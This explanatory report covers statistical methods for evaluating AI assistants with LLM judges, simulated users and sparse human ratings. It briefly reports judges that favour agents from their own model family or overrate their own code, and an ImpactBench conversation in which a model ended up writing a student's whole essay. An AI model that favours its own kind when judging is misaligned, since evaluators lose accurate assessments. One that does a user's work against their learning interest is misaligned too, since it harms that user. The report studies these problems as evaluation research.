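Hong and Potteiger's model achieved a correlation of 0.65 with customers' ratings. At that correlation, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, the best weight is 0.83 and the corrected mean is 3.49 instead of 3.50.

The gain matters more when the maker compares two versions with 400 ratings each. If each version also has 10,000 unrated conversations, a correlation of 0.65 reduces the margin on the difference from 0.17 to 0.13, which is still too wide to detect an improvement of 0.1 reliably. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the margin to 0.08.

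Collecting more unrated conversations wouldn't help much. Even with an unlimited supply, each human rating combined with the model's scores is worth at most 1/(1 − r²) human ratings alone, so with r at 0.65 the maker could raise the equivalent number of ratings only from 674 to 693. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) found the same pattern in a test on shopping searches. Adding an LLM judge's verdicts on 60,000 searches to human labels for 30 searches cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as labeling 18 more searches would have. Verdicts on only 3,000 searches did almost as well, and would have cost about $47 instead of $946.

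Divekar also used the method to rank three variants of a live search system from 100 human labels and 8,400 automatic judgments. A later experiment on customers confirmed the ranking, while the judge's uncorrected scores couldn't separate the variants. The result is encouraging, but a random guess would order three variants correctly one time in six.

### High agreement doesn't remove the need for a correction

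Significance tests on an LLM judge's uncorrected scores can find false differences between systems even when the judge agrees closely with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated judges with various biases and amounts of noise, then ran standard significance tests on their scores for systems that were equally good. For ratings on a five-point scale, the tests found false differences most often when the standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect.

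A judge's bias is more likely to produce a false finding when the judge is otherwise accurate, because significance tests compare the size of a difference with the amount of random noise. Suppose a judge scores one version slightly higher because its answers are longer. Noise hides this difference if the judge is otherwise erratic, but with less noise the same difference can be statistically significant and be mistaken for a difference in quality.

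Arawjo illustrates the opposite error with constructed data on an assistant that gives feedback on practice job interviews. New instructions made the feedback plainer and improved it by 1.5 points out of 25, but they also made it shorter, and the judge scored longer feedback higher. The judge's scores for 60 interviews showed a difference of −0.08 points. Correcting them with human ratings of 15 interviews gave an estimate of 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). The judge's agreement with the human ratings was 0.83, so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the error.

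### Other ways to use the same scores

PPI++ assumes that ratings rise with scores along a straight line. Suppose ratings average 3.0 for conversations scored 3, 3.0 for those scored 4, and 4.5 for those scored 5. No straight line fits this well. *Isotonic calibration* replaces each score with the average rating of conversations that have similar scores, and merges neighbouring groups wherever the average would otherwise fall as the score rises. Here it would turn scores of 3, 4 and 5 into 3.0, 3.0 and 4.5.

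Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that, in large samples, isotonic calibration gives the lowest variance of any transformation that never reverses the order of the scores. A straight-line calibration gives the same large-sample precision as PPI++. In their simulations and tests on real data, the calibrated versions often beat the original PPI and at least matched PPI++. The proof doesn't cover a sample of 30 ratings, where the steps in the fitted curve could mostly follow noise. Isotonic calibration also can't correct scores that put conversations in the wrong order.

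The maker can also use the scores earlier, to decide which conversations people should rate. It would sort all 10,400 by score, divide them into ten groups of 1,040, and get ratings for 40 random conversations from each. The estimate is then

Σ (group's share of all conversations) × (average rating in the group)

Here that is the average of the ten group averages. This *stratified* sample can't contain too many low-scoring conversations by chance, so PPI has little left to correct.

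Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much a fixed correction adds after stratification. They used three datasets of human preferences between chatbot replies and one of judgments on whether sources supported an AI's answers. They hid all the human labels and revealed only those each method selected, up to a quarter of the total in the main comparisons. After stratification into ten groups, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. They recommend starting with the stratified average, which needs no fitted weight.

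More elaborate sampling was risky. Collecting extra labels on items where the model's confidence was low helped in some datasets and hurt in others, because people sometimes disagreed most, with the model or with one another, on items where its confidence was high. Using a first batch of labels to plan the second improved the estimates for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but the usual 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

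Stratification is harder with users than with paid annotators, who can rate a conversation weeks later. Users have to rate it while they still remember it, so the maker's software would have to score each conversation as it ends and then ask for a rating with a probability set for that score group.

### A test on users of a coding agent

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) applied PPI to user satisfaction with OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and runs code. Each time the agent stopped, users saw a prompt in the chat window to rate it from one to five stars. About 15,000 people used the agent in more than 36,000 sessions. They rated 1,747 of these sessions, or about 5%, and the average rating was 4.07 stars.

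The researchers described each session with 15 features. A language model supplied nine, including the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had misunderstood the request. The other six came from the log and covered the number of messages and five actions in Git, the program developers use to save and share versions of their code. The researchers trained three standard statistical models to predict the stars from these features, and had three LLM judges predict them from the full sessions.

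| Predictor | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.27 | 1.03 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| o3 as judge | 0.22 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.14 | 2.05 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.23 | 1.70 |

The judges' errors are much larger because the judges were too pessimistic. This hardly matters for PPI, because the correction removes a constant error. The correlation determines the gain in precision. All six correlations are low, and the best judge's is almost as high as logistic regression's.

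Chen and colleagues then ran four A/B tests that randomly assigned each new conversation to one of two versions of the agent. Each test lasted two to three weeks and collected at least 150 ratings per version. The table gives the change in users' ratings with its 95% interval, first from the ratings alone and then with the random forest's predictions added.

| Change to the agent | Ratings alone | With predictions | Narrower by |
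|---|---|---|---|
| From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | 5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) | 61.5% |
| From Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) | 26% |
| Showing users the agent's plan | 5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | 3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) | 65% |
| A different limit on steps kept in memory | 3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | 5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) | 5.5% |

It is worth asking users because their preferences can differ from benchmark results. Users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5, even though GPT-5 did better on six of the seven coding benchmarks the researchers compared.

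On average, the intervals became 39.5% narrower, and two results became statistically significant. The narrowing is far greater than the predictor's accuracy can explain. With about 20 unrated sessions for each rated one, a correlation of 0.29 should narrow an interval by about 4%, and logistic regression narrowed the intervals by an average of 4.0% across the four tests. To narrow an interval by 61.5%, the random forest's predictions would need to correlate with the ratings at about 0.95.

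A random forest can reach a correlation of 0.95 on the data it was trained on. Chen and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.29 on held-out sessions, but they don't say whether the predictions behind the intervals were also for held-out sessions. The most likely explanation is that the forest was trained on the same ratings that were supposed to reveal its errors. The result for GPT-5 was significant from the ratings alone, so this problem doesn't affect it. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for showing the plan need confirmation.

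### Ratings that serve twice

To see why such reuse is harmful, suppose the invented assistant's state model had memorised all 400 ratings. Its average error on them would be zero, so the correction would also be zero. The "corrected" mean would then be the model's uncorrected average on the other 10,000 conversations, and the interval around it would be very narrow because the model would appear to make no mistakes.

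A prompt can overfit in the same way, though less completely. Arawjo counts even informal changes as a breach of the method, such as rewording the prompt after reading a few disagreements. The reworded prompt then suits the conversations in the human sample better than new ones, so the correction underestimates the model's error.

Ratings that influenced the model therefore have to be left out of the correction. If the maker used 80 of the 400 ratings to learn a metric, the remaining 320 give a standard error of 0.052 instead of 0.046, at a correlation of 0.65. A maker that trains a classifier can avoid most of this loss of precision by *cross-fitting*. It splits the 400 conversations into five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this for each part, so that every conversation is scored by a model that wasn't trained on its rating. This doesn't work for a prompt that a developer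 has adjusted by hand after reading all 400 conversations.

### When users choose whether to respond

The argument that the correction is unbiased assumes a random sample of human ratings, but most ratings come from volunteers. This self-selection was one reason to doubt the gap between rated and unrated sessions in Hong and Potteiger's customer-support data.

Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on all 15 features. Raters had sent noticeably more messages, and the other differences were small. This comparison can't rule out that raters were happier than non-raters whose sessions looked the same. An A/B test offers some protection, because a bias that is equal in both versions cancels out. But rated sessions with GPT-5 contained about 30% fewer user messages than those with Claude Sonnet 4, so different kinds of people may have rated the two models, and the bias may not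 have been equal.

If the log shows who tends to respond, the maker can give more weight to ratings from people who seldom do. Suppose that, instead of a random sample, its 400 ratings came from volunteers:

| Type of conversation | All conversations | Rated | Response rate | Model's average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes with a landlord | 4,000 | 40 | 1% | 1.0 |
| Everything else | 6,400 | 360 | 5.6% | 0.2 |

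The unweighted average over the 400 ratings suggests that the model overstates satisfaction by 0.28 points. But disputes make up 38% of conversations and only 10% of ratings. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by dividing each error by the probability that a conversation of that type gets a rating. Each rated dispute then represents 100 conversations, and each other rated conversation represents about 18. With these weights, the estimated overstatement is 0.51 points. If the model's scores average 3.90 over all 10,400 conversations, the corrected mean is 3.39 with weighting and 3.62 without it.

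In general, with M conversations in total and a response probability π for each, the estimate is

(average score over all M) + (1/M) × Σ (rating − score)/π

where the sum runs over the rated conversations. When everyone is equally likely to respond, the weights are equal and the second term is the ordinary average difference.

Weighting assumes that ratings are *missing at random*, meaning that among conversations of the same type, the model's average error is the same for people who respond and people who don't. If tenants who lost a dispute are too upset to rate, the 40 who did respond may have had better outcomes. If the model overstates the satisfaction of the tenants who didn't respond by 1.5 points, the true overall overstatement would be 0.70, and no one could tell from the log. Every type of conversation also needs some chance of getting a rating, because weighting can't correct for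 a group that never responds.

Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. In this example, 40 of the 400 ratings determine more than a third of the result. If errors vary equally in both groups, the weighted average of the 400 differences is about as precise as an unweighted average of 210.

The maker can test the assumption by drawing a random sample of users who gave no rating and sending them reminders or offering payment. If their ratings differ from the weighted estimate for similar conversations, the weights don't account for some difference between users who rate and users who don't. Some of the sampled users will still refuse, but the maker will know how many.

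### Very few ratings

In practice, the maker has to estimate λ from the same ratings it uses for the correction. With a dozen ratings, a few chance matches can make a poor model look useful, so the maker gives the model too much weight and reports an interval that is too narrow.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) simulated this with LLM judges that compared pairs of coding agents. Software tests determined the right answers. The 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference 89.5% of the time with 20 labelled tasks and 94.4% of the time with 160.

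Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each version and gives no corrected statistics below 15. Many researchers calculate confidence intervals with the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing one and measures how much the result changes. In simulations with fewer than 100 cases, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow. For a proportion, such as the share of users who were satisfied, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, a formula that remains reliable in small samples.

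The simulations also suggest that a judge is worth using when r² is at least 0.4, since each human rating then counts for as much as about 1.5 ratings without the judge. Below 0.2, the gain is too small to justify the effort. Hong and Potteiger's model just meets the 0.4 threshold, with an r² of 0.42, while the best predictor for OpenHands is far below it, at 0.08.

PPI therefore helps little with the rare subjects that made a state model attractive. At a correlation of 0.65, the maker's eight ratings for conversations about medication would be as informative as 13 or 14 ratings without PPI, if eight were enough to estimate the weight.

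### How many ratings a model can save

Everything so far depends on how high the correlation can go. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, derived a limit for outcomes that are either good or bad. Let b be the share of cases in which the evaluated system succeeds, and let a be the share in which the judge's verdict is correct. They proved that

if 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then r² ≤ 0.5

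Since a human rating combined with the judge's verdicts is worth at most 1/(1 − r²) ratings used alone, the judge can at best double the value of each rating, however many cases it scores. There is also a proof that no other unbiased method can get more out of the same random sample of labels and verdicts, unless it models how the verdicts depend on the content of each case.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 100 are not. A state model that labels everyone satisfied is right 90% of the time but provides no information. Another model is also right 90% of the time, but it identifies all 100 dissatisfied users and wrongly labels 100 satisfied users as dissatisfied. Its r² is 0.44, so each human rating combined with its scores is worth up to 1.8 ratings alone. No model with 90% agreement can do better here, because even one that finds every dissatisfied user also labels 100 satisfied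 users as dissatisfied.

Dorner and colleagues had in mind tasks such as exam questions, where a ≤ b means that the judge is no better at the task than the system it evaluates. This is usual when a developer tests a new model that is stronger than any available judge. For satisfaction, a ≤ b means that the state model agrees with users no more often than a rule that calls every user satisfied, which is right in a share b of cases. The limit applies to any such state model, and when most users are satisfied, the rule is surprisingly hard to beat.

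The formula 1/(1 − r²) applies to ratings from 1 to 5, which the theorem doesn't cover. A model needs a correlation (r) above 0.71 with users' ratings to more than double the value of each rating. Hong and Potteiger's model came close to that correlation.

In tests on a multiple-choice exam and a set of chatbot comparisons, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two, and was often far smaller, except when strong models judged a much weaker one. Dorner and colleagues suggest several ways around this limit. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system can raise the limit from two to four, and such a judge is realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A developer with plenty of data can train a specialised evaluator. Stratified sampling might also help. Letting the judge express its uncertainty as a probability helped a little in their tests, although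 they rarely saw a factor above two for the strongest models.

Judges have improved a great deal since 2024, but so have the systems they evaluate, and Li's 2026 results are well within the limit. They also show that the saving tends to shrink when a developer compares two versions on the same tasks. The two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has to be right about the few on which they differ. With 80 labelled tasks, PPI++ narrowed the interval for two coding agents from 14.9 to 14.2 percentage points, while the untuned method widened it to 19.8. For web-browsing agents that experts had assessed, PPI++ narrowed the interval more, from 15.8 to 13.8 points. When the verdicts of three judges were combined, each label in the coding comparisons could be worth at most 1.15 labels, up from 1.08.

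One possible reply to the limit is that individual people are noisy too, so a developer that only wants to know which of two systems people prefer might need fewer verdicts from a judge than votes from people. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preregistered 2026 study, found some support for this. Two LLM judges reliably picked the system that people preferred on 22 of 23 pairs after only 25 verdicts, while people needed 50 or more votes on eight of the pairs. But three other judges failed to reliably pick the preferred system on 6, 8 and 16 of the pairs at any sample size tested. A developer can't tell which kind of judge it has without collecting human votes.

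## Comparing AI systems and tasks outside the calibration data

Prediction-powered inference needs new ratings for every system. If the maker of the invented assistant wants 400 ratings for each of ten candidate versions, it has to collect 4,000, and the candidates don't have users yet. The maker would need fewer ratings if it learned once how the state model's scores relate to ratings and applied the same correction to every candidate. *Transport* means applying a calibration made on one system, task, group or period to another. It gives the right answer only if the state model makes the same errors in both cases.

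### A correction that makes the error worse

Suppose the current version of an assistant solves 70% of users' problems and a candidate version solves 60%. Users of either version give a 4 when the assistant solves their problem and a 2 when it doesn't. The state model scores every solved conversation at 4.5. It scores unsolved conversations at 3.5 for the current version but at 4.0 for the candidate, because the candidate apologises warmly and warmth raises the model's scores.

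| | Current version | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Average uncorrected score | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Average after the current version's correction | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Users' average rating | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The candidate's uncorrected score is 0.1 higher than the current version's, although users like the candidate less. Applying the current version's correction doubles this lead to 0.2, because a one-point difference in that version's scores (3.5 to 4.5) corresponds to a two-point difference in its ratings (2 to 4). The correction doubles every difference in score, including the part that comes from warmth.

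Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. LLM judges marked biology answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but one judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points lower. Correcting for the judge's errors with one calibration set for both models widened Gemma's estimated deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

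That correction has a simple formula:

true success rate = (share judged right + specificity − 1) / J

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If the judge favours one system in a way the correction doesn't account for, dividing by J magnifies the error. With a J of 0.4, an uncorrected advantage of 4 points becomes 10. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it was close to guessing on Gemma's.

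When each model had its own calibration set, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but the interval (5.9 to 23.7) just missed the true value. This could be bad luck, since Fiedler used only one split of the questions, though a very poor judge also provides little useful information.

A shared correction can mislead when two models score almost the same, as it did on the maths questions. The models were 0.3 points apart, and Mistral Large's J didn't differ significantly between them, but the shared correction put Gemma a statistically significant 8.9 points behind. Separate calibration sets gave a difference of 0.9 points, with an interval that contained the true difference.

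Developers can adjust for judges' known biases, but an adjustment tuned on one provider's models may not suit another's. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that judges' bias towards long answers differs between model families. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes correcting a judge for many groups of answers at once, such as those from its own model family, and the method reduced errors even for groups nobody had specified. A candidate with an unfamiliar style would still need its own test.

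### Testing whether a calibration transfers

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, make that test part of the evaluation. Their method has six steps:

1. Every system answers the same prompts, and a cheap judge scores all the answers.
2. A more trusted source labels a small random slice of one system's answers. These are the reference labels.
3. Isotonic calibration converts each score into the label it predicts. A fuller version first combines the score with the length of the answer.
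4. The average of the converted scores is the system's estimated level. A bootstrap that repeats the calibration 2,000 times gives the interval, which therefore includes uncertainty about the calibration itself.
5. The trusted source labels 50 to 200 answers from each other system. The *residual* of an answer is its label minus its converted score. If the average residual is significantly different from zero, the calibration has failed for that system.
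6. After a failure, the evaluator either recalibrates with the system's own labels or refuses to report a level for it.

The average residual is the amount by which the estimate is wrong. For the maker's candidate, it is 3.2 − 3.6, or −0.4. If ratings vary around the converted scores with a standard deviation of about 0.9, the average of 100 residuals has a margin of error of 0.18, so the test would easily detect this error. But even with 200 ratings, it would miss an error of 0.1 about two times in three. Passing the test therefore rules out large errors but is little help in deciding which of two nearly tied systems is better.

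Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The base system was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The other four were a second run of the same model, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system told to give poor and confusing answers. With reference labels for 5% of the base system's answers, the method ordered 99% of pairs of systems correctly. The average over all the sample sizes and label fractions they tried was 94%.

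The uncorrected judge already averaged 91%, so calibration improved the ranking less than a reader might infer from the 99%. Calibrating on the score alone raised the average only to 92%, and adjusting for length produced the rest of the gain. Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately bad system. If both methods always ordered those four correctly, the uncorrected judge ordered 85% of the remaining pairs correctly, and the full method 91%.

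Calibration made a much larger difference to the levels. In 50 repetitions, none of the uncorrected judge's 95% intervals contained the true value. Those intervals allowed for random noise but not for bias. With calibration and the bootstrap in step 4, about 95% of intervals contained the true value.

The deliberately bad system failed the residual test, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other three passed. Landesberg and Narayan keep its rank but reject its estimated score. This is safe because the system came last even though the error inflated its score. In the maker's example, the error inflates the leading system's score, so a failed test has to invalidate the ranking too. Landesberg and Narayan recommend the test when differences are small, but they also let teams postpone it when only the order matters, which is risky because this kind of error could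 change the order.

GPT-5 supplied the reference labels instead of people, and the cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, also from OpenAI. The experiment shows that a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's scores, which is probably easier than predicting users' ratings. A judge's agreement with people can also depend heavily on which people did the rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Both panels' average ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the gap. A judge calibrated to a stronger model, or to experts, may still need a separate calibration to users.

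The saving would also be smaller if the labels came from people. Calibration cut the cost of comparing the five systems from $55 to about $4, but that excludes the tests in step 5. Testing four systems takes another 200 to 800 labels, while the calibration took about 250. If a maker has to get these labels from users, the tests could cost more than the calibration.

One way to avoid generating new answers is to reuse the old system's logs, giving more weight to answers that the new system would have been likely to write. Landesberg and Narayan found that this method ordered only 38% of pairs correctly, and 47% after they stabilised the weights, which is no better than chance. The old system rarely wrote the kind of answer that the new one would give.

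### Far apart and nearly equal

Many companies use no human ratings when they choose between versions of an agent. A simulated user talks to each version, an LLM judge scores the conversations, and the company releases the version with the higher score. *GAUGE*, by Bodhwani, Tran and Wei of Amazon (2026), measured how often this method picks the better version.

They tested 25 configurations of 14 models from six providers in about 3,700 simulated conversations. The tasks were retail and airline requests from τ²-bench, a successor to the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used. τ²-bench verifies success mainly with the same kind of database check. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read each conversation along with the agent's actions in the database. It scored the service from 1 to 7, giving most weight to whether the agent followed policy and resolved the request.

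*Ranking validity* is the degree to which a score puts AI systems in the same order as the outcome that matters. The judge's scores correlated strongly with verified success (rank correlation 0.94). When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the judge scored the worse one higher in only 0.9% of 211 pairs. When they differed by less, it did so in 31% of 87 pairs (95% interval 11.6% to 50%). Most real choices are between agents this close, since 55% of pairs in the top half of the ranking were less than 10 points apart.

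Some of the 31% may come from errors in the benchmark rather than the judge. Most agents' success rates have a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the benchmark itself may misorder two agents that are 5 points apart. Bodhwani and colleagues reply that an error in the benchmark would make every judge look wrong on the same pairs. Of the 60 close pairs that at least one of five scores got wrong, only four were wrong on all five. But if two agents are truly equal, each score orders them more or less at random, so the scores needn't agree. The interval is also wide enough that the problem could be mild or as bad as chance.

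A few agents show how style can affect the ranking. The table gives each one's verified success rate and its rank among the 25 agents by success and by two judges' scores. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words.

| Agent | Success | Rank by success | Rank by Claude Opus 4.8 | Rank by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, temperature 0.7 | 87% | 1 | 4 | 9 |
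| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, temperature 0.7 | 74% | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, temperature 0.7 | 59% | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Mistral Small | 28% | 25 | 23 | 23 |

Both judges ranked OpenAI's three agents in the top three places. GPT-5.5 also wrongly ranked an agent that succeeded 59% of the time above one that succeeded 87% of the time, a difference too large to count as a near tie.

Bodhwani and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.8 favours Claude agents. The gap between its scores for Claude agents and for other agents was 0.75 points more favourable to Claude than the same gap in GPT-5.5's scores. This difference could also arise because GPT-5.5 underrates Claude agents or overrates others. Landesberg and Narayan have clearer evidence from code, where tests establish which answers are right. GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by a small but significant 0.065 on a scale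 from 0 to 1.

Adding judges didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The average of four judges also ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of close pairs. The error rate fell only when Bodhwani and colleagues declined to rank pairs whose scores were within sampling noise of each other. It was 14.8% on the close pairs they still ranked, which probably means four mistakes in 27 pairs.

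### Satisfying conversations that failed

Bodhwani and colleagues told their main judge to consider whether the agent had resolved the request. They also tested asking only about satisfaction, as many evaluators do. Three people read 150 conversations without knowing the outcomes and rated satisfaction from 1 to 7. They rated 40 conversations as satisfying (5 or more), but the agent had failed the task in 23 of those (57.5%).

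The failure rate among the 40 conversations the panel found satisfying was 57.5%, almost the same as the overall rate of 57.3%, so the panel's satisfaction gave no indication of whether the agent had succeeded. With so few conversations, the 95% interval for the 57.5% runs from about 42% to 72%. The correlation between satisfaction and success over all 150 conversations, which was −0.15, is better evidence and makes a strong positive relationship very unlikely in this sample.

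The sample included versions of an agent that the researchers had deliberately broken. One stopped after six steps and never completed a task, but it was polite and apparently helpful until then. The panel gave it a higher average score (4.64) than seven of the eight working versions, although the panel read only about a dozen conversations per version.

The panel members were reading about somebody else's order, whereas a real customer would eventually notice that the refund hadn't arrived. Ratings fall sharply once people learn that an answer was wrong. Zhou and colleagues also found that people consider most conversations successful even when they fail this kind of database check, so the check may be too strict. The result applies best to ratings that people give before they know the outcome, which is when most products ask for them.

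The main judge was more informative. The agent had failed in 20.0% of the conversations that judge approved, compared with 40.2% overall. A language model that saw only the dialogue and rated how it felt did little better than chance, with a failure rate of 32.7% among the conversations it approved. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that the main judge did better because it had access to evidence. But the two models also answered different questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of the instructions.

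The satisfaction-only model still ordered about 90% of the widely separated pairs correctly. More capable agents tend to be both more pleasant and more successful, so a satisfaction score can rank widely separated systems well even if it gives almost no information about a single conversation. Such a ranking depends on pleasantness and success rising together, which stops happening when a developer makes an agent more pleasant without making it more competent. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* similarly found that five judges' single verdicts barely agreed with people's votes (a median kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance), but that without the worst judge, the median rank correlation across nine systems was 0.78, equivalent to ordering 32 of 36 pairs correctly.

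### Moving to another task

The Claude Opus 4.8 judge's scores had a rank correlation with success of 0.95 for retail requests and 0.80 for airline requests. Bodhwani and colleagues found that judges' scores varied much less on airline requests, and argue that this explains the lower correlation without making the judge less valid. But the agents' success rates varied about as much on both kinds of request, so the judge was evidently worse at distinguishing between agents on airline requests.

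Satisfaction was also more misleading on some tasks than on others. Of the conversations that the satisfaction-only model approved, 24.1% of the retail ones and 62.1% of the airline ones failed. In a separate set of maths tutoring sessions, people rated 31 sessions at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those (38.7%) ended with a wrong answer. Differences in task difficulty probably explain part of this variation, because approvals based on an uninformative rating will include more failures where failures are more common.

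A calibration can be wrong for a new task even if the judge is equally accurate on the old and new tasks. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 80% of satisfied users and 80% of dissatisfied ones. If half of the people who ask about recipes are satisfied, 80% of those judged satisfied really are. If only 20% of the people who ask about evictions are satisfied, the figure drops to 50%. A calibration made on recipe questions would therefore overstate satisfaction among people who ask about evictions.

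Landesberg and Narayan measured this effect on human preferences between pairs of answers. When they changed the share of wins in the calibration sample from about half to 30% or 70%, their calibrated estimates moved by 0.14 in the same direction. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity stayed within 0.007, but when the samples matched, its error was more than three times that of the calibrated estimates. It therefore works well when the mix of good and bad outcomes changes, but Fiedler's results show that it can fail badly when the judge treats two systems differently.

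Bodhwani and colleagues report two further failures of transport:

- Whether a conversation reached a normal end is a free signal. It correlated at 0.87 with success among 12 versions of one agent, where the broken versions usually stopped too early. Among the 25 agents, the correlation fell to 0.51, because 96.5% of the failed conversations ended normally.
- They used human ratings to adjust the judge's scores for six simulated personalities, such as impatient or anxious customers. The correlation with success rose from 0.71 to 0.80 on the personalities used for the adjustment. On personalities left out of it, the correlation was 0.68, worse than with no adjustment.

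### Judging behaviour at scale

Simulated users and LLM judges now let researchers compare AI systems on hundreds of criteria at once. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, collected 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks. Some criteria describe desirable behavior, such as encouraging a user to think through a decision, and others describe harmful behavior, such as claiming to understand the user better than other people do. For each criterion, they wrote three scenarios, with a teenage and an adult version of each, and ran them on ten models, producing 48,540 conversations of up to six turns.

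The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. The simulated users deliberately pushed the models towards failure, so these rates don't measure how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases. This figure appears to cover only 36 conversations on four criteria, all from one of the 26 benchmarks, which would mean the judge and the experts agreed on 30 of them (95% interval 68% to 92%). It doesn't show how well the judge would agree with experts on the other 805 criteria. The experts also often disagreed with one another. For example, pairs of experts gave the same verdict only 44.4% of the time on whether a model had supported a learner step by step.

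The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested. It ranked second overall on both kinds of criteria, behind GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family. Both may deserve their rankings, but confirming this would require a second judge from another company or human verdicts on each model.

Terra and Luna were also nearly tied on desirable behaviour. Terra led by 0.2 points (95% interval −1.3 to 1.7), but leaving out either of two benchmarks put Luna ahead. Terra led by 2.1 points in avoiding harmful behaviour (0.4 to 3.8) and stayed ahead when any single benchmark was removed. Even that interval accounts only for the choice of criteria, not for errors by the judge and the simulated user.

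No real users took part in ImpactBench's conversations, so the benchmark measures how AI systems behave but not how that behaviour affects people. In one conversation, a simulated student under time pressure asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline, and the model eventually wrote the whole essay. The benchmark can record that the model did the student's work, but it can't show whether a real student would have learned less. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign real students to different assistants and later test them without one. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their scores as "behavioral proxies for human impact". Evaluators can use the scores to decide which behaviour to study in people first.

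### Choosing between systems

After choosing its target, the maker should write down the smallest difference that would matter. For example, if the target is users' average rating, a difference below 0.1 points might be too small to change the decision.

The state model can first rank all ten candidates. To know how large a score gap it can trust, the maker needs past versions with both model scores and human ratings, much as Meta compared its reward model's predictions with real reactions across ten models. In a test of AI memory systems, *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) found that a one-point gap on the judge's 10-point scale didn't reflect a real difference, while gaps of two points or more nearly always matched people's verdicts. The maker can't reuse that threshold, because it would be different for another judge or task.

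The maker then collects perhaps 200 new ratings for each of the leading candidates and the version in service, from random conversations on the same mix of subjects. It can do this by giving the candidates to a small random share of users. For any two systems,

corrected difference = difference in converted scores + difference in average residuals

In the earlier example, the candidate leads by 0.2 in converted scores, but its average residual is −0.4, compared with 0 for the current version. The corrected difference is −0.2, so the current version is better. With 200 ratings of each version, the margin of error is about 0.18.

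The maker can accept the state model's order when the corrected difference has the same sign as the model's difference and its interval excludes zero. If one candidate scores 0.5 higher and the residuals are about equal for both, 200 ratings per system are plenty.

If the interval includes zero, further human ratings should go only to the tied systems. With a state model that correlates at 0.65 with ratings and 10,000 unrated conversations per system, the maker needs about 330 ratings per system for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,400 per system. More judges or simulated conversations can't replace these ratings, because they would mostly repeat the same errors. If the interval shows that any difference is too small to matter, the maker can stop and choose the cheaper system.

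It should withhold a verdict in these cases:

- The interval still includes differences that matter in both directions when the budget for ratings runs out.
- A candidate fails the residual test and the maker has too few ratings to calibrate it separately.
- The state model can barely tell good conversations from bad ones for one of the systems, as Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.
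- Many of a candidate's scores lie outside the range in the calibration sample. Landesberg and Narayan use 5% as the limit, because isotonic calibration simply repeats its last value beyond that range.
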